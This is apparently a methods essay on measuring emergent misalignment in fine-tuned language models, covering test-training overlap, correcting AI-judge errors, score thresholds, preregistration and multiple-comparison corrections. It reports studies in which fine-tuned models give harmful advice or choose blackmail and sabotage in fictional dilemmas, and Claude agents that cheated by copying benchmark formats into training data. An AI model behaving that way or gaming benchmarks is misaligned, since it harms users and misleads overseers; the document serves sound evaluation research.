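Schreiber and Goldstein compared insecure code with reckless medical advice as training data, using their own 240 prompts about harm, deception and power. Reckless medical advice produced significant misalignment in all 12 open models. Insecure code did so on at least one seed in five of the 12 models, and in 28% of all combinations of model and seed.

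They attribute the difference to overlap in subject, since advice that endangers patients is close to questions about harm and safety. Their results on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, support this. Medical training made 7 of the 12 models less truthful (58%), similar to the rate for code training (50%). The medical data did much more damage than the code only on the test that resembled the medical data. However, the datasets also differ in format and in how obvious the harm is, so subject may not be the only reason.

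Overlap also affected how well early stopping appeared to work. Stopping early had usually avoided misalignment from insecure code while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned, but it never did so with medical advice on the same 240 prompts. A precaution can therefore look effective because the test is unlike the training data.

Li and colleagues measured similarity directly. They averaged the starting model's activations for the training prompts, then calculated the distance from that average to the activations for each of 822 prompts written by real chatbot users. The further away a prompt was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's response tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that ranking prompts by distance exactly reversed their ranking by misalignment. For the starting models, the average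 was only −0.07.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the response to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time before calculating it, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer of the model with the strongest result. For the three advice datasets, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where nearby prompts were not noticeably more open-ended but distance still predicted misalignment.

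### Harm that distant tests miss

A test that resembles the training data is sometimes the only one that reveals a problem. In their September 2026 study, Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on examples that were appropriate in their own context. One set of 1,000 examples recommended keeping and sharing data where that is good practice, as in research. The test then asked about cases where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as an app's records of its users. This table shows misalignment rates for Llama-3.2-3B before and after training on the data-sharing examples:

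| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, written to match the training set | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| Gender equality | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Physical safety | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| The eight emergent misalignment questions | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Harmless requests from XSTest | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Harmless requests from WildJailbreak | 3.4% | 3.8% |

A researcher who used only the last three tests would have concluded that the training was safe. The same pattern appeared in the other models and subjects. After training on examples in which selecting by sex is normal, such as animal breeding, the four models gave misaligned answers to questions about gender equality 29% to 51% of the time, compared with 0.6% to 3.4% before training.

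Bakman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write each test question as a counterpart to a training example. The test therefore concentrates on cases likely to trigger the problem, and the 31.2% is not an estimate for privacy questions in general. When they had a related model reword the privacy questions as differently as possible, misalignment fell but stayed well above its original level, which suggests that shared words explain only part of the effect. The reworded questions kept the same goals and constraints, so shared structure could explain much of the rest.

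In a further experiment, Bakman and colleagues used examples that people had written for other purposes. They picked 391 questions from the Dolly collection that require choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid because of the risk of a flat tyre. Training on these made the models more likely to make unfair choices between groups of people, and the increase was larger than after training on 391 random Dolly examples. Since both sets involved a similar amount of fine-tuning, this shows that the content of the examples mattered.

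The proposed remedy has only been tested on questions similar to those used in training. Adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to about its original level. But those questions and the test questions came from a random split of the same generated set, so the result does not show that the remedy would work on privacy questions from another source.

Matched pairs of questions can isolate the effect of one kind of overlap. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked each test question in two versions, one ordinary and one about fish or the sea. The model gave no misaligned responses to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its responses to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The two questions are otherwise nearly identical, so the likely cause is the subject that the fishing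 question shares with the training data.

### Designs that test further transfer

A test that resembles the training data can make alignment training look more successful than it is. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from choosing actions such as blackmail and sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. Training on better responses, which more often discussed the assistant's values, reduced it to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. A much smaller dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked about as well on the original test as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, and better in an audit.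 Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used tests that resembled the training data to different degrees. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's original training and its later training as an assistant. The researchers took a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing aligned actions. A second copy got the same number of documents about AIs choosing misaligned actions, and a third got none. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

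The test closest to the training data used the multiple-choice questions that the documents were based on. As expected, the model trained on aligned documents scored highest and the one trained on misaligned documents scored lowest. The gap was smaller on questions based on an AI safety textbook. In five of the seven chat tests, the two models had similar scores. In the agentic tests, which gave the models tasks to carry out, the average scores of all three models did not differ significantly.

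The misaligned documents were an essential control because both models with extra documents scored at least as well as the model without them on every chat test. If OpenAI had compared only aligned documents with no documents, it could have credited the aligned content with gains that misaligned content also produced. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences on individual tests may be due to chance. The result also covers only one kind of document. Anthropic used a different kind, documents about a model's intended values, and found that after midtraining on them, fine-tuning on simple chats could improve the model's behaviour in complex agentic tasks.

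Another safeguard is to hide a test from whoever designs the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of Claude agents develop training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. For each failure, the agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) but not the questions, and one more benchmark was completely hidden from them. For all ten failures, the model trained with the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

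Chen and colleagues labelled each hidden benchmark by the kind of transfer it tested. The power-seeking test used new games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised. The hallucination test used a different dataset, and the test for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing, used a task with tools. The ten successes therefore differ in how closely the test resembled what the agents had optimised. Most of the hidden benchmarks were also public, and the agents could search the web, so the agents might have known about these benchmarks. A second program checked the agents' code and rejected any method that used benchmark data.

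Optimising for a single benchmark produced much narrower improvements. One team optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%, respectively. Some agents deliberately tried to make their training data resemble the test. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and ten of these involved training data that copied a benchmark's format.

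Once a hidden test has been used to choose a method, it is no longer an independent test of that method. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, then used a separate automated audit as an independent test of the one they chose.

### A result table from near to far

Suppose the 200 training conversations in the invented study are all about arithmetic and one language model wrote them all. The researcher tests the fine-tuned model on four sets of 100 new items, each further from the training data than the last. To keep the example simple, the starting model gives 75 aligned responses in every set.

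| Test set | Overlap with the training set | Items gained | Items lost | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic conversations by the same language model | Format, author, subject | 22 | 2 | +20 (11 to 29) |
| Arithmetic conversations by several people | Format, subject | 15 | 4 | +11 (3 to 20) |
| Conversations by people about law, cooking and travel | Format | 12 | 6 | +6 (−2 to 14) |
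| Tasks in which the model has to report an error in its own work | None of the five kinds | 9 | 8 | +1 (−7 to 9) |

The intervals use Newcombe's method. The data do not show that the training works for new authors but not for new subjects, even though the improvement is significant in the first two rows and not in the last two. The second and third rows differ by only 5 points (p = 0.40), and detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 1,100 items in each row. The first and last rows differ by 19 points (p = 0.002), so the effect does shrink somewhere between them.

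The average change across the four rows is 9.5 points, but this depends on how many near and far tests the researcher included. Averaging different behaviours causes a similar problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, using prompts outside the training subject and matched harmless prompts, and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently.

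A full study would add other seeds and a control fine-tune on the same conversations without the admissions of error. The researcher should choose the test sets before seeing any results, because it would be easy to leave out those least like the training data afterward. If the control showed no change, the researcher could write that the training made this model more likely to admit mistakes in arithmetic conversations, including conversations written by other authors. For other subjects, the data would be compatible with effects from a 2-point fall to a 14-point rise.

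## Measure the errors of the AI judge

The near-to-far comparison, like every rate before it, depends on a judge to decide which responses are aligned. The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a misaligned response that it labels aligned, and a false alarm is an aligned response that it labels misaligned. Its sensitivity is the share of misaligned responses it catches, and its specificity is the share of aligned responses it passes. The rate it reports is therefore

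observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The paper measures the rate of correct answers, so in it, sensitivity means the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

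### Two corrections

Kaplan tested a medical judge on 200 questions with known good and bad answers. It passed every good answer but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. With reasoning off, the fully harmful Qwen model gave answers that the same judge labelled harmful 54% of the time. Correcting for the harmful answers the judge misses gives 0.54/0.77, or about 70%. This assumes the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from the model as from the dataset. If the model's bad advice is cruder than the subtle examples it learned from, the judge probably misses less of it and 70% is too high.

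False alarms matter more when misalignment is rare. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity and labels 3% of responses misaligned. The corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 1%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 11 are misaligned and the judge catches ten of them, but it also flags about 20 of the 989 aligned ones. About two-thirds of the flagged responses are therefore false alarms, and the judge would still flag about 2% of responses from a perfectly aligned model.

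At a true rate of about 17%, this judge's misses and false alarms cancel out. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. If the observed rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, and the researcher should report zero with an upper limit.

### When the errors cancel

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same before and after fine-tuning, then

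observed change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. This holds when testing whether anything changed, because a true change of zero gives an observed change of zero on average. But the judge's errors still make a real change look smaller. With 77% sensitivity and no false alarms, a 30-point rise looks like 23 points. With the same judge, an equivalence test meant to rule out a true change of 5 points needs a bound of 3.9 points on the observed change.

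The harder condition is that the judge's error rates stay the same after training. Suppose 1% of responses are misaligned both before and after training, and the judge catches 90% of them each time. If training changes the model's writing style and this lowers the judge's specificity from 99.5% to 96%, the observed misalignment rate rises from 1.4% to 4.9% even though the model is no more misaligned. Kaplan's null test cannot detect this because both of its samples come from the same model, with the same style.

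*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case, using exam questions with known answers, in which an AI judge reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

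Applying one correction to both models made the error larger, at −33 points. Correcting each model separately gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The PPI++ method starts from human labels of each model's own answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It got the direction right but put the difference at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and weakening the claim if they differ between models.

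### Style mistaken for misalignment

Judges react to style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote responses in different styles while keeping their meaning. When the responses were retold as stories, the share of unsafe ones that three safety judges missed rose by 12 to 24 percentage points. A model that learned to tell stories could therefore seem safer than before. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologies could also sway judges. A judge's agreement with human labels poorly predicted whether such features would sway it, because most human-labelled datasets do not control for them.

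Style can also make a harmless model look misaligned. Students at Georgia Tech trained Qwen3-4B on several ordinary datasets and used GPT-4o to judge its answers to the 48 emergent misalignment questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. After training on fiction, the model answered practical questions in rambling, fictional prose, which the judge often marked as misaligned. The judge also marked down models that replied with database queries or structured data. The students then described the training data to the judge and told it to disregard habits carried over from training. Misalignment rates fell, and only traces remained on some kinds of question after training on finance and fiction.

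However, the revised instructions may have led the judge to excuse some harmful answers. One of the fiction model's flagged answers was odd in style, but it also gave dangerous advice, encouraging an untrained user to go scuba diving in the sea. Another told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The students attributed that answer to the small model's ignorance, but ignorance is hard to distinguish from misalignment using the answer alone.

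*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, another forum post, checks its judge more closely. Its author trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten with swear words. The original judge gave one profane but harmless description of a seed vault 10 out of 100 for alignment. The author switched judges and told the new one to ignore profanity, but some bias remained.

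The author then read the 75 responses that the new judge had rated worst. Only ten were clearly malicious and two more were selfish. The starting model had given no malicious responses, so the training did some harm, but far less than the judge's scores suggested. Many responses were rude or selfish in the way a person who swears a lot might be, whereas models trained on insecure code can sound like cartoon villains. The author knew which model had written the responses. The author also read only the worst-rated ones, so the review could not find malicious responses that the judge had missed.

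One remedy is to ask the judge a narrower question. *Safer or Luckier?* suggests asking whether a response contains a specific kind of harm instead of how safe it is. The judge in the invented study already has a narrow question, which is whether the assistant disclosed its mistake. A control model fine-tuned on text in the same style also helps, because style should then affect the judge's verdicts on both models equally.

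### What published checks establish

Kaplan's main judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice, so it added little random noise. This consistency doesn't show that the labels were right, because a judge that labelled every response aligned would agree with itself 100% of the time and have a sensitivity of zero. Studies have tested accuracy in different ways. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of misaligned behaviour in AI agents, compared its judge with a human expert.

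| Study | Responses | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, self-interest and other topics | 60 | The author (20) and an AI assistant (all 60) | 96% agreement on clear replies |
| Kaplan, harmful requests | 72 | Reviewers | 71 labels agreed |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 100 | A second AI judge | Kappa 0.65 |
| *AM-Bench* | 105 | A human expert | Kappa 0.79 |
| Liu and colleagues | 320 | Human labels, blind to condition | 85.1% sensitivity, 98.9% specificity |

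Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It doesn't show which way the errors go. In *AM-Bench*, the judge often classified neutral phrases as malicious, so its errors probably inflated the misalignment rate. But a kappa of 0.79 could equally come from a judge that misses too many misaligned responses.

Kaplan's 96% leaves out replies that took no clear position, which are the hardest to label. Even if all 60 replies had counted, the 95% interval would run from about 88% to 99%, and a person labelled only 20 of the 60.

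Schreiber and Goldstein's check used no human labels. Their two judges differed by an average of 2.3 points on the 10-point scale, and the second gave a score of 0 or 10 twice as often as the first. On the 100 responses, the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code models was 1.04 points according to one judge and 0.54 according to the other. With such a small sample, that disagreement could be due to chance. Even perfect agreement would not show that the judges were right, since two language models can make the same errors.

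Liu and colleagues' check is the most useful because its results fit directly into the correction formula. Their percentages correspond to the judge catching 40 of 47 misaligned responses and wrongly flagging three of 273 aligned ones. The judge did worse in a second audit of 80 outputs, which deliberately included borderline cases. All 14 responses it flagged were misaligned, but the human rater found 20 more that it had missed. A judge's sensitivity therefore depends on how blatant the misalignment is, and a check on obvious cases will overestimate it.

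### What 60 or 100 labels can support

A small validation sample gives uncertain estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the final interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/a + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here P is the observed rate in n responses, T is the corrected rate, Se is the sensitivity measured on m misaligned responses, and Sp is the specificity measured on a aligned ones. The first term is the usual sampling error. The other two come from the validation sample, so judging more responses does not reduce them. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to each validation count, an adjustment similar to the one in Wilson's interval.

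The table applies their method to 400 independent responses and a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity in validation. The corrected rates are 1.1% and 20.5%.

| Human labels | Interval if the judge flags 3% | Interval if the judge flags 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None, judge assumed perfect | 1.7% to 5.2% | 16% to 24% |
| 60 (10 misaligned, 50 aligned) | 0% to 5.9% | 13% to 31% |
| 100 (50 misaligned, 50 aligned) | 0% to 5.5% | 12% to 26% |
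| 1,000 (500 misaligned, 500 aligned) | 0% to 3.9% | 16% to 25% |

With 100 labels, the interval for the higher rate is nearly twice as wide as the one that assumes a perfect judge. For the lower rate, the interval still includes zero even with 1,000 labels. Most of the uncertainty in the lower rate comes from the false-alarm rate, so nearly all the extra labels should go to aligned responses. For Kaplan's medical result, the same approach gives a corrected interval of roughly 60% to 80%, compared with 48% to 60% for the uncorrected rate.

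*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. People label a small set of responses to estimate the judge's errors, and the judge labels a much larger set. The researcher then calculates the failure rate the judge would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit. For a limit of 5% and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, that is 2% + 0.88 × 5%, or 6.4%. The model passes only if the reported rate is far enough below 6.4% to allow for chance in both sets of labels. With 1,000 judged responses and 50 human labels of each kind, the reported rate must be below 3.0%. With 500 human labels of aligned responses instead of 50, it only has to be below 4.8%.

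Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety data, and the rate at which it wrongly passed models generally stayed near the chosen 5%. However, the method relies on a bell-curve approximation, which fails for rare events. If the judge raises no false alarms on 50 aligned responses, the formula sets its false-alarm rate to exactly zero, although the exact interval runs up to 7.1%. Feng and colleagues suggest using exact intervals in such cases.

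Human labels alone can also be more informative than a corrected judge. By Feng and colleagues' rule, the judge in the example helps if the true failure rate is 20% and the limit is 25%, but not if the rate is 2% and the limit is 5%. Lee and colleagues similarly find that a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity improves on human labels only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judged responses. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough to improve on human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test.

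The invented study has only 80 responses, so two people could label all of them in an afternoon without knowing which model wrote each one. In a larger study where misalignment is rare, people can read every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a judge flags 12 of 400 responses and readers confirm four. If they also read 100 of the unflagged responses and find nothing wrong, the misalignment rate in the test is at least 1%, and misaligned responses that the judge missed could raise it by up to about 3 percentage points.

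### Score thresholds

Many emergent misalignment studies have the judge score alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, then count a response as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50. Small changes to these rules can greatly change the measured misalignment rate. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on legal data had a misalignment rate of 26.9% if a score exactly at the threshold counted as aligned and 42.0% if it counted as misaligned. Averaging over the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, gave 32.7% either way. Switching the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised another model's rate from 3.7% to 8.0% on the same responses.

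The direction of an effect is usually more stable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recalculated its results at five thresholds from 20 to 40, using about 500,000 stored scores. Further training reduced misalignment in more than 96% of 75 runs at every threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein classified all 23 combinations of model and seed the same way whether they compared average scores or the share of scores below 3. Such checks take little extra work if the raw scores are kept, but they test only the threshold, since every version uses the same judge.

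### Incoherent answers and refusals

Researchers discard incoherent responses because a judge may give nonsense a low alignment score. If those responses were kept, as Nadaf points out, the misalignment rate would rise whenever the model became less fluent. But discarding them also changes the rate's denominator. Suppose a starting model gives 100 coherent responses, ten of them misaligned. After fine-tuning, 40 of the aligned responses become nonsense and nothing else changes. The ten misaligned responses are still 10% of all responses, but they are now 17% of the coherent ones.

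Studies differ in how they handle incoherent responses and refusals. Nadaf divides by all responses, while Dubiński and colleagues first remove both incoherent responses and refusals. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* counts refusals as aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* counts them as aligned when the danger is harmful help, but excludes them when the test compares an answer with a known fact, because a refusal provides nothing to compare. This is sensible, but a model that starts refusing the questions it used to get wrong will then appear to improve.

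Replies that take no position cause a similar problem. Kaplan's judge had to put every reply into a category, even when the model had misunderstood the question. Leaving out the replies that took no position did not change the main findings, but three effects whose intervals had narrowly excluded zero now had intervals that included it. One was a 6-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen. Readers can make the same check if researchers publish the number of aligned, misaligned, refused, incoherent and unclear replies for each model.

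## Fix the questions and the analysis before seeing the results

Researchers can reasonably disagree about how to count a refusal or where to set a judge's threshold. If they decide after seeing the results, they can unintentionally favour the conclusion they hoped for. The choice of test questions can introduce the same bias, and the best-documented example is in research on emergent misalignment.

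### Eight selected questions and 48 registered ones

Betley and colleagues tested their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on two lists of questions. They pre-registered a list of 48, committing to it in a dated plan before collecting the data, and chose the other eight afterwards. The misalignment rate was about 6% on the 48 questions and 20% on the eight. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the team picked the eight for "showcasing interesting behavior" and suspect that this selection explains the gap.

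Selection can raise a rate by favouring questions that got bad responses by chance, or by favouring questions that are more provocative. Asking each question many times removes most of the luck, so the second explanation probably matters more. When Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o, the insecure-code model again did worse, relative to the secure-code model, on the eight questions than on the list of 48. The 20% figure may therefore hold up fairly well on the same eight questions, but it is a poor estimate for others.

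The critic who objected to the bad-advice datasets also complained that this study's insecure-code model was indistinguishable from a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, trained to comply with harmful requests. Their rates on the 48 pre-registered questions were 5.7% and 5.2%. The complaint is fair, but the true rates could still differ. If the difference between the two models varied across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the average difference would run from about −2 to 3 points. The average rates on these questions are therefore no evidence that insecure code has an effect that jailbreaking does not. The comparison also leaves open whether insecure code made GPT-4o worse than it was before training.

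One could reply that a demonstration may choose its examples, and Schreiber and Goldstein accept that the original work demonstrated the core phenomenon. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) explain why a striking example is not always sound evidence. In early research on ape language, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Her trainers treated this as evidence of language without working out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. Betley and colleagues did have a baseline, since the starting model gave no misaligned responses to the eight questions.

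The eight questions therefore support the claim that training on insecure code can make GPT-4o give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The 48 questions support a claim about how often this happens, but only for questions like those 48, which cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans, and medical advice, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). Neither list was a sample of what ordinary users ask.

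### Other choices that can follow the results

| Choice | How the results can influence it | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Keeping the questions with striking answers | The full list |
| Checkpoint | Reporting the step with the largest effect | One step, usually the last |
| Judge threshold | Moving the cut-off until the difference is significant | The cut-off, and how to count a score exactly on it |
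| Learning rate | Keeping the value that gives the clearest effect | A value, or a rule that ignores the misalignment rate |
| Seed | Training again until a model misbehaves | The seeds, all of which the researcher will report |
| Subgroup | Reporting the one topic that shows an effect | The topics to compare |
| Stopping point | Adding items until the p-value falls below 0.05 | The number of items |

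Reporting only the best seed and testing repeatedly as items are added can each have a sizeable effect on the results. If the standard deviation between training runs is 4 points, the best of three seeds will score, on average, 3.4 points above the true mean. A researcher who adds items in five equal batches and tests after each one has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%, even though each test is correct.

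Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can change a result. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number seen first. Vaccaro combined nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers to make 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from the reverse of anchoring to anchoring much stronger than is usual in people. Some of that range must reflect real differences between models and questions, but a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

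Some settings can't be fixed in advance because they need trial and error, but researchers can choose them using separate data. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) labels a checkpoint dangerous if its misalignment rate exceeds 6%, a threshold chosen using only calibration data. The study also picks learning rates that keep the model's outputs coherent, which is safer than picking them by the size of the effect.

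### Several measures and Holm's correction

Suppose a training set has no effect, and a researcher tests for one on seven independent measures, such as honesty, flattery and caution. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all seven do is 0.95^7, or about 70%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%. That chance is usually lower if the measures are related, because their errors tend to occur together.

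Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the measures are related. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The divisor falls by one at each step, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that is too large. With four measures, it might go like this:

| Measure | p-value | Threshold | Result |
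|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| Flattery | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| Caution | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Not significant, so stop |
| Privacy | 0.200 | Not tested | Not significant |

Without a correction, caution would also have counted as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.0125 for every test, so under it only honesty would have counted as significant.

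The correction makes significance harder to reach in a small study. With seven measures, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0071, so the exact McNemar test needs at least nine improved items instead of six, even if none gets worse. It is often better to name one main measure in advance, test it at the full 5% level, and treat the rest as secondary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that the plan also define which tests the correction covers. Otherwise, a researcher can later leave out inconvenient tests to make the correction milder.

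### Why selected effects shrink

Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose training improves a model by 10 points and the study's standard error is 7 points. An estimate has to be at least 13.7 points to be significant, so every significant estimate is too high. Such a study has about 30% power, and its significant estimates average about 18 points, nearly twice the true effect. Repeat studies would average about 10 points, so the effect would seem to shrink even if nobody had made a mistake.

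Kaplan's estimate for self-interest fits this pattern. It shrank from about 18 points in the preliminary run (interval 7 to 30) to 12 on new questions (8 to 17). The effect on accepting oversight, the other behaviour Kaplan chose from that run, shrank more. Aligned answers fell by about 16 points at first, a borderline result, but by only about 3 points on new questions. The new questions may also have been less provocative. Kaplan left the preliminary data out of the final estimates, so the selection did not bias them.

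The same thing has happened on a large scale in psychology. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published studies. Of the original results, 97% were significant, compared with 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

### How many significant findings are true?

The chance that a significant finding is true depends on the significance threshold, the power of the study and how plausible the idea was beforehand:

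share of significant findings that are true = (prior × power)/(prior × power + (1 − prior) × threshold)

The prior is the share of tested ideas that are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas with 30% power and a 5% significance threshold, and 10% of the ideas are true. They detect 30 of the 100 true ideas and get false positives for 45 of the 900 false ones, so 30 of the 75 significant findings, or 40%, are true. If only results in the predicted direction count, false positives fall by about half and the share rises to 57%.

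Trying several measures makes this worse. If researchers run seven independent tests of each idea and report any significant result, they find nearly all the true ideas but also get false positives for 30% of the false ones. The share of findings that are true falls from 40% to 25%.

### Setting the prior for a surprising result

Nobody knows the true prior, and a prior is especially hard to set for a result that surprises experts. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls it "a little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect.

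This is a reason to choose a low prior, but not one close to zero. Researchers tend to survey experts about results they already find surprising, so the experts' surprise is partly due to selection. Experimental results are also hard to predict in general. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system built to predict which of two research ideas would work better was right 77% of the time on its main test, where guessing would be right half the time.

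A practical approach is to try several priors and see whether the conclusion changes. The table gives the share of significant findings that are true:

| Prior | p < 0.05, 30% power | p < 0.05, 80% power | p < 0.001, 30% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 14% | 75% |
| 10% | 40% | 64% | 97% |
| 50% | 86% | 94% | 99.7% |

Someone who gave emergent misalignment a 1% chance should have remained doubtful after a p-value just under 0.05, but not after a much smaller one. But the formula covers only false positives due to chance, and a biased judge can produce a tiny p-value even when there is no real effect.

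The prior should also change as evidence accumulates. A researcher who now trains a new open model on insecure code should base the prior on Schreiber and Goldstein's results, in which 5 of 12 open models showed the effect on at least one seed, rather than on the experts' original surprise.

### A one-page plan for the invented study

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, adapt the eight fields of AsPredicted, a free registration website, to experiments with language models. The researcher in the invented study could fill them in as follows:

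| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data so far | Ten pilot conversations, which are not in the test. The training run has not started, and neither model has seen the 40 test items. |
| Hypothesis | After training, this model will admit its mistake more often in conversations like these 40. |
| Outcome | Share of responses that disclose the mistake. Two people label all 80 without knowing which model wrote them, and a third settles disagreements. The AI judge's labels are secondary. |
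| Conditions | Exact version of the starting model; the attached 200 examples, training settings and prompts; seed 1; final checkpoint; temperature 0.7; one response per item. |
| Analysis | Exact two-sided McNemar test at 5%, with Newcombe's 95% interval. Flattery and caution are secondary, with Holm's correction across the two. |
| Exclusions | None. Refusals and incoherent responses count as not disclosing. A second analysis leaves them out. |
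| Sample size | 40 items, with no additions. Power is just over a third for a 15-point rise, so a non-significant result will not count as evidence of no effect. |
| Other | If the starting model admits its mistake in all ten pilot conversations, use the attached harder set of 40. If training crashes, restart with the same seed and report the crash. |

The rule about the harder set follows Vaccaro's advice on staged designs. Researchers may let a plan depend on pilot results as long as they specify beforehand which result leads to which change.

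If the labels matched those in the original study, the researcher would have to report a non-significant result. Without the plan, the researcher would be tempted to switch to the textbook interval, which barely excludes zero.

### Can researchers get around a plan?

Training on 200 examples costs little, so a researcher could try many versions in private and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. This is in reply to some economists who conclude that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro's template includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. A dishonest researcher can lie in answering it, but the answer would be a dated record of the lie. Publishing the code does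 not reveal the earlier attempts, since it lets others repeat only the version the researcher kept.

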